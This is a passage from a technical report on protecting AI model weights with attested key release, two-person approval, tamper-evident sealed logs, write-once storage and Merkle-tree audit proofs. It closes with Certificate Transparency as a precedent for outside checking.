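3. The enclave sends this document and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with those that the developer has approved.
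5. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key, and returns it. Only the enclave has the private key that opens it.

AWS supports this for its Nitro Enclaves and, through NitroTPM, for whole virtual machines. According to AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, a key policy can require a particular measurement, and a request without an attestation document then fails. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Google's Confidential Space and Azure's Confidential VMs as comparable services. *Lockbox* (2026), a design for processing sensitive documents on Azure, uses Azure Key Vault to record the time of each key-unwrapping operation and the identity that requested it. A reviewer can then look for unexpected requests.

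Attestation improves the log as well as restricting key release. A storage gateway may have to rely on the requester to report its own code version, whereas AWS adds the enclave's identifier and the hash of its software image to the log entry. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* notes that these fields appear only when the request included a signed attestation document. If the developer allows only attested software to open the weights, any successful decryption entry without those fields deserves immediate investigation.

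Such an entry could appear because someone had weakened the policy. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the customer's account full access, including decryption. The developer has to remove that broad permission, because adding a rule for attested enclaves does not cancel it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, and grants themselves decryption rights "with a simple policy edit". The log should show the edit and the decryption, but by then the attacker has the weights.

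A developer can avoid relying on its cloud administrator account by running its own KMS on its own machine. It then has to build that KMS securely, validate attestation documents correctly, and protect the connection between the KMS and the cloud. Another option is to put the KMS inside the same TEE as the model, so the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively demanding this arrangement. No outside KMS would then record the release, so the developer would depend on the software inside the TEE to send out a log entry before using the key.

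Anthropic outlined a system for its own models in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). A keyserver would release decryption keys only to a small loading program that had proved which software it was running. Anthropic was also exploring having other parties check the code and manage independent keyservers, which would put some key records outside the developer's control. The company called the work early and said it was too soon to forecast specific designs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this general kind by mid-2027.

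Newer designs place a broker between the enclave and the KMS. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running attested programs across a cluster, uses encrypted model weights as its worked example. Its broker checks the measured software, the program's identity, and whether the policy allows that combination to have the requested key. In one mode, the broker forwards the program's attestation report to a service run by the customer, so the customer can record which program receives the key. In the other, the broker attests itself to the customer's KMS and receives the plaintext key. The KMS would then log the broker as the recipient, and an investigator would need the broker's own log to find out which program got the key.

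Attestation depends on hardware that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) also warns of operational risks that remain even when the cryptography between the enclave and KMS is correct.

### Requiring two approvers

Thiergart and colleagues propose a two-person rule for sensitive operations on weights, which the developer can also extend to key releases. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access would give a coworker a business reason and ask them to grant it for a limited time.

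To tie approval to the key, each approver can sign the exact request, including the file, the pieces, the receiving machine and the expiry time. A release service checks that two different people signed the same text, logs both signatures, and only then calls the KMS. The KMS policy must refuse requests from anyone other than the release service, or an engineer could bypass it. Approval in a chat message protects much less, because the engineer can still request a different file afterwards.

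Shamir's secret sharing can enforce a similar rule without a single service that an intruder could take over. The key is a number hidden in a formula, and each holder gets one point on the formula's graph. For example, if the key is 7 and the formula is the line 7 + 5x, three holders could get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, so the first two holders can compute 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point alone reveals nothing about the key. To require t holders, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1.

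*EigenAI* (2026), a system for running AI models with verifiable results, splits a private key among several KMS nodes in this way. Each node checks the enclave's attestation before sending its share. If each node also kept its own log, a scheme that required three of five shares would leave at least three records of each release, and a thief would have to take over three nodes to obtain the key without leaving a record. Two nodes could fail without stopping the service. The enclave assembles the complete key in its memory, so the split protects the key only until its release.

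People cannot carefully review 500 routine loads a day and may start approving them without reading. Instead, two people can approve each new version of the serving software, and the KMS then releases keys automatically to machines that attest to running it. Two people would still need to approve each read by an individual engineer, each export to a new location and each emergency release. Every change to the key policy would also need two approvers, since an administrator who can edit the policy alone can remove the requirement for a second approver.

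## Sealing log entries and storing them write-once

The storage gateway and the KMS log every read of the weights and every key release, and a thief who reaches those log entries will want to change or delete them. A developer can seal each entry by attaching a value that no longer matches if anyone changes the entry, and then keep the sealed log on write-once storage, which refuses deletions. The developer needs to do both because a thief can wipe a sealed log from an ordinary disk, and write-once storage doesn't protect an entry that the thief altered before it got there.

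### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. If m_i is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, the log service computes

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)`

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end and h_0 is a fixed starting value. A change to one entry changes its own hash and every hash after it.

A toy function shows how this works with three entries, which record reads by groups 211, 212 and 213. The function multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the group number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0. (A real hash is far longer.)

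| Entry | Group | Original hash | Hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 212, changed to 221 | 91 | 3 |
| 3 | 213 | 56 | 49 |

If an intruder changes 212 to 221 but leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 3 where the log has 91 and sees the mismatch. But the hash function is public, so the intruder can also replace 91 with 3 and 56 with 49. The forged chain is then as consistent as the original, and a computer can recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds. The auditor can catch the forgery only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, 56, kept where the intruder cannot change it.

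The log service therefore has to send its latest hash elsewhere, and an intruder can rewrite any entries logged since the last copy. In the running example, that is about 41,700 piece reads if the service sends a copy every hour and about 700 if it sends one every minute. Sending a 32-byte hash every second takes less than 3 MB a day, so the developer has little reason to send copies less often.

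*Accountability of Things* (2023), a logging scheme for smart devices, uses an outside server in this way. Each device sends the server batches of hashes, which reveal only the entries' times, along with the current value of its chain. That value also covers entries the device has not yet sent, so an intruder cannot drop them undetected. This protection fails if the intruder can recompute an earlier chain value. Doing so would be easy on a device that still holds its whole log and a known starting value, but a secret key prevents it.

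### Keys that the machine erases

An ordinary MAC is no use once an intruder has found its key on the logging machine. Forward-secure authentication limits the damage by replacing the key after every entry:

`tag_i = MAC(K_i, m_i)`

`K_(i+1) = H(K_i), then erase K_i`

In 1997, Bellare and Yee defined the underlying property, which they called forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey published a related design in 1999. According to *EmLog* (2017), this design combined changing MAC keys with a hash chain, and the logging device shared its first key with a trusted verifier.

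Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after it has sealed three entries. Its memory holds K_4, but K_1, K_2 and K_3 are gone. To change the second entry, the intruder needs a new tag made with K_2, and computing K_2 from K_4 would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. The auditor has kept K_1 on another machine and can compute each later key in turn to check every tag. The method protects the record of the break-in and everything before it, but from the fourth entry onwards the intruder has the right keys and can write anything with valid tags.

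Sealing also assumes that the attacker had to break in. A dishonest administrator of the log machine may have had full control since before K_1 existed, in which case no entry is safe. The people who run the log machine should therefore not be able to read the weights.

Anyone who has the auditor's copy of K_1 can forge the entire log, so that copy needs protection too, and outsiders have to trust that the auditor has not forged the log. Researchers have tried to solve this with signatures that anyone can check. One such design, FssAgg, combines the signatures on all the entries, but *EmLog* reports that a later researcher recovered secret keys and forged logs in two FssAgg variants and a similar scheme, LogFAS. The tree-shaped logs described in the next section serve outside readers better.

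Implementation details can weaken this method. Bellare and Yee changed the key once per time interval, so an intruder who breaks in during an interval gets the key for every entry sealed since the interval began. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer* (2022), use each key for only one entry. They also warn that a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may remove an instruction to overwrite an old key because the instruction appears useless. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory can also preserve a key after it has been erased from the running machine.

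*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) adapts another design, SealFS, for robots. Each robot could start with one long random key and use a fresh stretch of it for each log record, instead of computing each key from the one before. A counter in a hardware security module tracks how much of the key has been used. At 32 bytes per entry, the running example would use 32 MB of key a day, or nearly 12 GB a year, and the auditor would need a copy of all of it.

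### Truncation and crashes

Deleting the end of a log is easier than changing the middle. If three entries each have their own tag and an intruder deletes the third along with its tag, the other two still pass every check, and the log looks as if nothing happened after the second.

One remedy is to have the machine seal a known message just before each audit. Hoang and his co-authors credit this idea to the inventors of KennyLoggings, an earlier system. Here the machine seals the message with K_4, but the auditor has received only two earlier entries and expects K_3, so the tag does not match. The intruder cannot produce a matching tag because the machine has erased K_3. This exposes the deletion, but only at the next audit.

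An aggregate tag makes the shortened log fail without a special message. The machine keeps one running tag for the whole log and combines each new tag with it using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. After three entries:

`T = tag_1 XOR tag_2 XOR tag_3`

The intruder has to remove tag_3 from T to pass off the first two entries as the whole log, but the machine discarded tag_3 after combining it into T, and nobody can recompute it without K_3. A developer can also have the log service write an entry every minute, even when nobody reads the weights, so that a log that stops early is easy to notice.

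In a crash attack, an intruder deletes the incriminating log entries and then crashes the machine to make the loss look accidental. A power failure can erase a machine's newest entries and leave a tag that no longer matches the log, so auditors learn to expect some damage. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) cites earlier researchers who found that every secure logging system at the time was vulnerable. The one system built to resist the attack, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their positions in the file, which makes it hard to find the ones to delete. The example's serving machines crash and reload routinely, so a thief could plausibly blame a crash for missing entries. If each machine sends its entries elsewhere as soon as it seals them, a crash can destroy very little.

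### The interval before sealing

A forward-secure log protects the record of a break-in only if the machine seals that record before the intruder takes control. The Linux kernel holds each audit record in a queue until a separate program collects it. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that records wait there for 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains full control within that time can remove the evidence before it is sealed. Hoang and co-authors add that the wait grows with the load on the machine, and that KennyLoggings was the only Linux logging system that withstood the attack.

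Key releases avoid this problem if the KMS waits for a receipt before releasing the key, because the log entry is then already on other machines. The kernel's records of reads lack this protection, and they may be the only evidence that someone read a forgotten local copy.

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings to close the interval between creating a record and sealing it. It computes the tag inside the kernel as soon as the record exists, before queueing the record. This added 340 nanoseconds to each logged event. The abstract of *Logging to the Danger Zone* gives a slowdown of 8 to 11 per cent for programs that generate many log records. Reading a single byte took up to 48 per cent longer when several threads were running, because they had to take turns at the sealing step. These delays would not matter for weights, since a 1 GB piece takes 0.8 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits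 per second.

To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and holds them in 3.2 MB of kernel memory. Hoang and his co-authors object that keeping so many secrets together gives an attacker more to find through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. They also found that KennyLoggings does not inherit Bellare and Yee's security proof, contrary to its paper's claim. The proof requires one secret for sealing and another for producing later secrets, but KennyLoggings uses the same key for both. A different proof can justify the design, so the finding does not amount to a working attack.

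Their own system, QuickLog2, uses separate secrets and an aggregate tag. It needs 48 bytes of secret memory and seals a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. On four server programs it added 4.4 to 5.9 per cent to the running time, roughly half as much as KennyLoggings. Checking an entry of that size took 73 nanoseconds, so an auditor could check a year of the example's piece reads in about half a minute. But because the whole log has one tag, a single altered entry makes the check fail without showing which entry was altered, and an investigator would have to doubt the whole log.

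### Nitro

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called Nitro. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 require users to modify and recompile the kernel, which few companies want to do on machines they depend on. Nitro instead uses eBPF, a Linux feature that checks that small programs are safe and then runs them inside the kernel.

Nitro gives each processor core its own key and aggregate tag, so cores do not have to wait for one another. In a test that imitated a mail server, it shrank the average record from 850 bytes to 24, which left less data to seal. Nitro can keep sealed records in memory for about a second, because the check will still fail if an intruder alters them there.

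Nitro also periodically saves a copy of the running tag, so an auditor can find the last point at which the log was intact. If these copies were readable, an intruder could delete the newest records, restore a tag saved before they existed, and produce a shorter log that passes verification. Zhao and colleagues point out that KennyLoggings has this weakness because it stores its tags in readable form. Nitro encrypts each saved tag with a secret that it then erases. The researchers tested this on two kinds of recorded attack, 20 times each. In every run, Nitro detected the alteration and correctly identified the unaltered records.

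The largest differences were in speed and lost records. By the researchers' account, Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than its rivals' under stress and 2 to 10 times lower on everyday programs such as a web browser and a database. They measured losses with seven stress tests, each repeated 30 times:

| System | Does it seal records? | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31 to 98% |
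| eAudit with Nitro's sealing method added | Yes | 10 to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0 to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0 to 2.2% |

Nitro's developers ran these tests themselves, on hardware and workloads they chose. The range of 31 to 98 per cent they report for other logging systems comes from QuickLog2 alone, while eAudit, which does not seal its records, came close to Nitro. Results also depend heavily on workload. QuickLog2 added about 5 per cent to running time in its inventors' tests of server programs, but between 16 and 895 per cent to processor time in the Nitro tests. The figures are good evidence that sealing need not cause heavy losses, but weaker evidence of how Nitro would perform on a given company's machines.

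A routine load of the weights should not come near these stress levels. If a serving group reads the 2 TB file 1 megabyte at a time over ten minutes, its machines together produce about 3,300 kernel records a second. The server programs in the QuickLog2 tests produced between 3,200 and 11,100 a second. But an intruder can flood a machine with other activity to make it drop records. If a stolen load took 2,000 piece reads and 2 per cent of their records were lost, 1,960 would remain, but a thief who needs only one key release might have that one record dropped. A lost record can also look like tampering. Nitro updates its tag before it puts a record in the buffer, so a record that the buffer then loses should make the check fail just as a deleted one would. Developers need a separate count of dropped records to tell lost records from deleted ones.

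A variant called Nitro-R saves space by dropping repeated events, such as identical file reads by the same program within one second. It removed 88 per cent of the records in the stress tests and 50 per cent in the others. A log of weight access has to record repeated reads of the same large file, so this variant would be a poor choice. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original for critical systems.

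Nitro cannot stop an intruder from erasing its records by wiping the disk. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot prevent this, and they suggest combining Nitro with special hardware, which a later section describes. A more common solution is to send the sealed log promptly to storage that the intruder cannot erase.

### Retention locks and who can lift them

Early write-once storage used optical discs that a laser could mark only once. Most current systems use ordinary disks behind software that blocks deletions until a set date, an arrangement called a retention lock. How well these systems protect the log depends on who can override that software.

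Amazon S3 offers such a lock, called Object Lock, with two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the retention period or delete an object early. This mode protects against accidents, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may obtain the permission. Compliance mode is the right choice for a log of weight access because no user can shorten the period or delete an object early, including the account's root user, who otherwise has every permission. The customer can still lengthen the period.

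The strict mode still has gaps. Object Lock protects each version of an object but lets users add newer versions under the same name. An intruder could upload a doctored log file, and an auditor who requests the file by name would receive the forgery. The original is still stored, but the auditor has to request that specific version. Closing the whole AWS account also removes locked objects, so the log should be kept in a separate account that the administrators of the weight systems cannot access. This may not be enough if both accounts belong to one corporate group, since the group's top administrator can close its member accounts. A second copy with another provider would survive such a closure.

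Separate accounts also let the developer divide permissions. The gateway and the KMS need permission only to add records, while reviewers need permission to read them. The few people who manage the log account should have no access to the weights, and any change to the account's settings should require two of them. Without this division, sending logs to another machine may just move the problem to a different part of the network, as *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* observes.

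The retention period should be longer than a theft could plausibly go unnoticed. A Microsoft storage link that granted too much access was public for almost three years, so a one-year lock would have expired long before anyone knew to investigate.

### CloudTrail's digest files

If a customer turns on log file validation in AWS CloudTrail, CloudTrail produces a digest file every hour that lists the hash of each log file from that hour. AWS signs the digest with a private key that the customer does not have. Each digest also includes the hash of the previous one, so the digests form a hash chain.

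If an intruder edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If the intruder also deletes the digest, the next one reveals the gap. CloudTrail produces a digest every hour, even when there is no activity, so a missing digest means something went wrong. An intruder with enough permissions can still turn CloudTrail off, which ends the chain of digests, or delete all the files unless a lock protects them.

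AWS holds the signing key, so an intruder who controls the developer's whole account cannot forge a digest. This is safer than keeping the key on the developer's own machine, but the developer has to trust AWS. Digest files cover only CloudTrail's records, so the developer has to seal the entries from its own gateway, scheduler and approval system by other means.

### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. It typically has a light source at the sending end, a sensor at the receiving end, and no return path. If the weight systems send their entries to the archive over such a link, an intruder who controls all of those systems still cannot reach entries already in the archive. The intruder can send false entries or stop sending them, but consecutive numbering and regular entries during quiet periods would reveal that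 entries had stopped.

An archive behind a one-way link cannot confirm that an entry arrived, so senders usually transmit everything more than once. It also cannot issue the signed receipt that the KMS needs before releasing a key. A developer that wants both signed receipts and a one-way archive can run a log service beside the KMS that issues the receipts and forwards a copy of each entry over the link.

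Any link out of the area where the weights are stored could also be used to steal them. The example's records average about 46 kilobits per second, and sending the 2 TB file at that rate would take nearly 11 years. But a release that restarted all 500 groups within ten minutes would need about 7 megabits per second. If the developer installed a 10-megabit link to handle this, a thief using its full capacity could send out the whole file, disguised as log entries, in 19 days. The thief would still have to retrieve it from the archive. The developer can prevent this by limiting the daily total as well as the speed, and by rejecting entries that do not fit a fixed format.

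### The rule for broker-dealers

Financial regulators have long required records that a company cannot quietly rewrite. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve many of their business records for three or six years. From 1997, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

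In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative to write-once storage that lets firms use a system that allows changes, provided it keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it, and can recreate the original record. Many firms had been running write-once archives only to satisfy the rule, separate from the systems they used every day.

The older requirement suits a log of weight access better. The audit-trail option makes sense for customer records, which staff may have good reason to correct. An access entry never needs editing, because a developer that finds a mistake can add a second entry to explain it. The audit-trail option also relies on the system to record each change accurately, and the intruder the developer fears most may control that system.

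The rule also requires someone to take responsibility for giving regulators the records if the firm does not. Before the amendment, this had to be an outside party with its own access to the archive. Firms can now appoint a senior executive instead. An outside party would be more useful for an AI developer, because after a suspected theft people will want to know whether the company itself removed any records.

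### Missing and false entries

Sealing and write-once storage protect only entries that a system has written, so they do not help if a thief copies a backup outside the gateway or turns off logging before first reading the weights.

Sealing and write-once storage protect false entries as well as true ones. If a thief's program gives the gateway a false code version, the log service will seal that claim and the archive will preserve it for years. An investigator can prove that nobody has altered the entry since 03:10, but needs other records, such as the network traffic from machine 3, to find out whether it was true.

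## Merkle trees: proving that nothing was removed

Checking that a log is intact with a hash chain requires reading much of the log. Suppose an outside auditor saved the chain's latest hash in March and wants to check in September that the log still contains everything it did in March. The auditor has to obtain every entry added since March and recompute the chain. Those entries name the developer's employees and machines, so the developer may be unwilling to share them. If the developer arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree instead, it can prove the same thing with about 30 hashes, without revealing any entries.

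### Building the tree

Laurie (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a specification also known as RFC 6962, gave rules for building such a tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), kept them. Both documents concern the certificates that identify websites, but the newer one notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data. If d_i is entry number i, and H is a hash function, the rules are:

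`leaf: L_i = H(0x00 || d_i)`

`node: N = H(0x01 || left || right)`

Here the single byte 0x00 marks that the software is hashing an entry, and 0x01 marks that it is joining two hashes. Without these bytes, a dishonest operator could join two hashes from inside the tree, present the result as a log entry, and produce a valid proof for an entry that never existed.

A log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, gives this tree, in which N03 is the node over entries 0 to 3:

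```
                    N07
             /               \
          N03                 N47
        /     \             /     \
     N01       N23       N45       N67
    /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
   L0   L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7
```

The operator signs N07 together with the number of entries, 8, to make a tree head. Changing entry 5 would change L5, N45, N47 and N07.

When the number of entries is not a power of two, the number of entries in the left branch is the largest power of two smaller than the total. In a log of six entries, the left branch covers entries 0 to 3 and the right branch covers entries 4 and 5, so the top hash is H(0x01 || N03 || N45).

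### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose entry 5 records group 212's read of piece 0417 at 03:10. An investigator has the entry and the signed tree head for eight entries, and wants to know whether the tree contains the entry. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of L4, N67 and N03. The investigator then does four calculations:

1. Hash the entry to get L5.
2. Join L4 and L5, and hash them to get N45.
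3. Join N45 and N67, and hash them to get N47.
4. Join N03 and N47, and hash them to get the top hash.

If the result matches the signed top hash, entry 5 is in the tree. The proof also establishes the entry's position, because the entry's number determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. The investigator receives only combined hashes for entries 0 to 3 and for entries 6 and 7, but receives the hash of entry 4 on its own, which can be a privacy problem.

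### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor who kept the tree head for six entries can ask for a consistency proof when the log reaches eight. The proof consists of N45, N67 and N03, and the auditor uses them to calculate both top hashes:

`old top hash = H(0x01 || N03 || N45)`

`new top hash = H(0x01 || N03 || H(0x01 || N45 || N67))`

If both results match the signed tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both trees, and the operator has only added to the log.

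If the operator deletes entry 5, moves the later entries up and adds another to bring the total back to eight, the node over positions 4 and 5 gets a new value because it now covers different entries. The check requires one value for that node that produces both the old and new top hashes, and neither the original value nor the new one does. To pass, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. If the operator instead cuts off the end of the log, the auditor can see from the next tree head that the number of entries has fallen.

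Swapping entries 4 and 5 fails for the same reason, since H(0x01 || L4 || L5) differs from H(0x01 || L5 || L4).

Backdating is slightly harder to catch. After a theft, an insider might want to add an approval that seems to predate the read. Inserting it among the first six entries changes N03 or N45, so the consistency proof fails. If the insider instead adds it at the end of the log with an earlier time, the proof passes because the old entries are unchanged, but the approval comes after entries with later times. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare each entry's time with its position.

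### How large the proofs are

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the top. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, so the proof needs about log2(n) hashes for a log of n entries. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, rounded up.

Over 30 months, the running example produces about 913 million piece-read entries. That is more than 2^29 (about 537 million) and less than 2^30 (about 1,074 million), so an inclusion proof takes at most 30 hashes. With 32-byte hashes and 500-byte entries, the two structures compare as follows:

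| Task after 30 months | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a randomly chosen entry is in the log | 456 million entries on average, or 228 GB | At most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes |
| Prove that the log only grew in the past day | 1,000,000 entries, or 0.5 GB | At most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes |

A chain that links hashes of entries instead of the entries themselves would cut the 228 GB to about 15 GB, which is still far too much to send for every query. Shortcuts in the chain are of limited help, because an auditor has to check them against every entry before relying on them.

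The chain's size matters much less to the developer's own reviewers, who have the whole log and can easily read half a gigabyte a day. The tree takes slightly more work to maintain, and after 30 months its hashes need about 58 GB on top of 457 GB of entries. The tree mainly helps the developer when it has to convince someone who does not have the log.

### Crosby and Wallach's untrusted logger

Forward-secure sealing relies on the logging machine being honest until an intruder takes it over. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed instead that the log's operator might be dishonest from the start. In their system, clients create events, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. After each new event, the logger signs a "commitment", equivalent to a tree head, that covers the log so far. Their "history tree" is nearly the same as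 the tree above but treats incomplete branches differently.

Clients need to be honest only while adding an event. They must pass the logger's commitment to an auditor immediately, so that they cannot later conspire with the logger to rewrite the event. At least one auditor must stay honest. For a log of weight access, the storage gateway and the KMS would be the clients, and the auditors should be people who do not report to the team that runs the log.

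Crosby and Wallach argue that frequent auditing is part of what makes a log tamper-evident. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular commitment can go back to an earlier point and write a different history from there. Every commitment therefore needs some chance of an audit. Random checks would probably catch an operator who tampers regularly, but they could miss one who tampers once to hide a single theft. In the running example, an auditor who checked a new tree head every minute would receive at most 1.4 MB of consistency proofs a day, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

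The researchers tested a prototype with four million events from 13 university servers, which they replayed 20 times to make a log of 80 million. They used one core of a desktop computer from 2007:

| Work done by the core | Events added per second |
|---|---|
| Everything, including a signature for each event | 1,750 |
| Everything except signatures | 10,500 |
| Adding events only, with other processors computing and signing commitments and answering audits | 38,000 |

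Even the lowest rate is slightly above the running example's peak of about 1,700 piece reads a second. Signing took 83 per cent of the processor's time. The researchers suggest signing one commitment for several events when the logger is busy. They estimated that one signature for every 16 events would allow about 17,000 events a second. A client would then receive a slightly later commitment and ask for proof that it includes the client's event.

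The prototype generated 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events that were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events chosen from the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. At the slower rate, an investigator could still get proofs for all 2,000 reads in a suspicious load in about a minute. The proofs from the whole log averaged 3,100 bytes, including labels for searching. An inclusion proof from a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average.

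The tree also works well with write-once storage. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the logger can write the hash permanently. After entry 3, for example, it writes L3, N23 and N03.

### Publishing tree heads without the entries

A developer can publish its tree heads without revealing the log's entries. A tree head consists of a hash, the number of entries and a signature, and anyone who keeps it can later detect a change to the entries it covers. The number of entries reveals how busy the log is. If the developer published a tree head every minute, a competitor could see the number jump when all 500 groups reloaded and infer that a new model had just gone into service. The developer can avoid this by sending frequent tree heads privately to auditors and publishing only one a day.

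Hashing alone does not keep an entry secret if someone can guess what it contains. The inclusion proof for entry 5 includes L4, and most access entries follow a predictable format. Suppose the recipient knows the date and needs only the group, the piece and the second of the read. With 500 groups, 2,000 pieces and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 86 billion combinations. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would find the right one in under 90 seconds.

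The remedy is to add a salt, a long random number chosen separately for each entry, before hashing:

`L_i = H(0x00 || salt_i || d_i)`

With a 32-byte salt, nobody can try all the possibilities, even if only one detail of the entry is unknown. The patent application *Verification System and Method with Extra Security for Lower-Entropy Input Records* (Buldas and Truu, 2014) uses a random number as a "blinding mask" for the same purpose. Salts for the 913 million entries would take up about 29 GB. The developer has to preserve them as carefully as the entries, because without an entry's salt it cannot prove that the entry is in the tree.

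To show an investigator the read of piece 0417, the developer supplies the entry, its salt, its inclusion proof and the tree head from that night. The developer keeps all other salts secret. The developer cannot find a salt that gives a different entry the old hash, since that would again require two inputs with the same hash.

Earlier proposals used tamper-evident logs for other confidential records. In March 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced a plan to let its partner hospitals check how it was processing patient data (DeepMind, 2017). According to Healthcare IT Today's *Google's DeepMind Rolling Out Bitcoin-Like Health Record Tracking To Hospitals* (2017), the design used a Merkle tree, and the hospitals would verify the entries. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) proposed a log in which people could query only the entries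 that concerned them.

### Showing that a selection is complete

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is genuine but not that the developer has disclosed every relevant entry. Suppose an investigator asks for all of group 212's reads on the night of the extra load. The developer could hand over the 2,000 reads from the routine load, each with a valid proof, and withhold the 2,000 that began at 03:10.

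The investigator could request every entry between two positions in the log. Entries are numbered consecutively, so any omission leaves a gap. At the average rate, the half-hour from 03:00 to 03:30 would contain about 21,000 entries, including many from groups unrelated to the investigation.

Crosby and Wallach describe a more selective method called Merkle aggregation. Each entry has labels, such as the group that made the read, and each node combines the labels of everything below it. The hashes also cover the labels. When the investigator asks for group 212's reads, the developer may leave out a branch only if its labels show that it contains none. The investigator can therefore check every omitted branch without seeing its entries. The developer must choose the label types when it creates the log, and a client that gives an entry the wrong label can hide it from searches.

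A developer can use the same labels to prove that it deleted only what its rules allowed. In one test, deleting all events except those from a single server removed 98 per cent of the events but only 95 per cent of the tree's nodes, because some nodes were needed to prove that the deletions were legitimate. Once a retention lock expires, a developer could use this method to delete records of routine loads but keep those of exports and changes to key policies.

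*Secure Audit Logs with Verifiable Excerpts* (Hartung, 2016) describes a different cryptographic scheme that lets a reader verify either an excerpt or the whole log, even if an intruder has taken control of the logging machine.

### What the proofs depend on

A Merkle tree binds the operator to the entries it committed to, whether or not they are true, so a false entry still gets a valid inclusion proof. According to the slides for Crosby and Wallach's paper, their system "cannot prevent 'junk' from being logged".

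The tree also cannot reveal an access that no system recorded, or a record that the log service discarded before adding it to the tree. For key releases, the developer can detect a discarded record if the KMS keeps the signed receipts it requires before releasing a key. An auditor can later demand an inclusion proof for each receipt, and a receipt without a matching entry is evidence that the log service misbehaved.

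Checking a consistency proof requires an earlier tree head. If nobody has kept one, an operator who holds the signing key can delete the record of the theft, rebuild the tree for all 913 million entries within hours, and sign a new top hash. Every proof from the new tree will pass. The operator must therefore give its tree heads to outsiders who will keep them, and those outsiders must compare tree heads with one another in case the operator has shown them different versions of the log.

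## Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public Merkle-tree logs that list the certificates identifying websites. Outsiders have kept and checked the logs' tree heads for years. CT's history includes false certificates that went unnoticed for 18 months and a log ruined by one faulty bit, so it is useful evidence of what outside checking could do for a log of weight access.

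### The problem with certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. A company called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. An attacker who has a false certificate and can intercept traffic can impersonate the bank. Before Certificate Transparency (CT), the bank would learn of the false certificate only if somebody happened to notice it.

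In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, reports that the attack produced over 500 false certificates and was used to spy on people in Iran. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the breach prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency (CT). CT makes a false certificate visible to the domain's owner but does not stop an authority from issuing it.

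### How a certificate gets into a log

1. The authority sends a nearly final version of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a promise to add the certificate to the log's tree within a set time, the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts the SCTs into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the SCTs and rejects the certificate if too few come from logs that the browser's maker has approved.
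5. Programs called monitors download new entries, check them against the log's tree heads, and alert domain owners to certificates for their names.

The promise lets an authority issue a certificate without waiting for the log to rebuild its tree. Older logs typically had 24 hours to add the entry. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* set a limit of one minute for logs of a newer design. A false certificate can do harm during the delay without appearing in any log, so a shorter limit gives an attacker less time.

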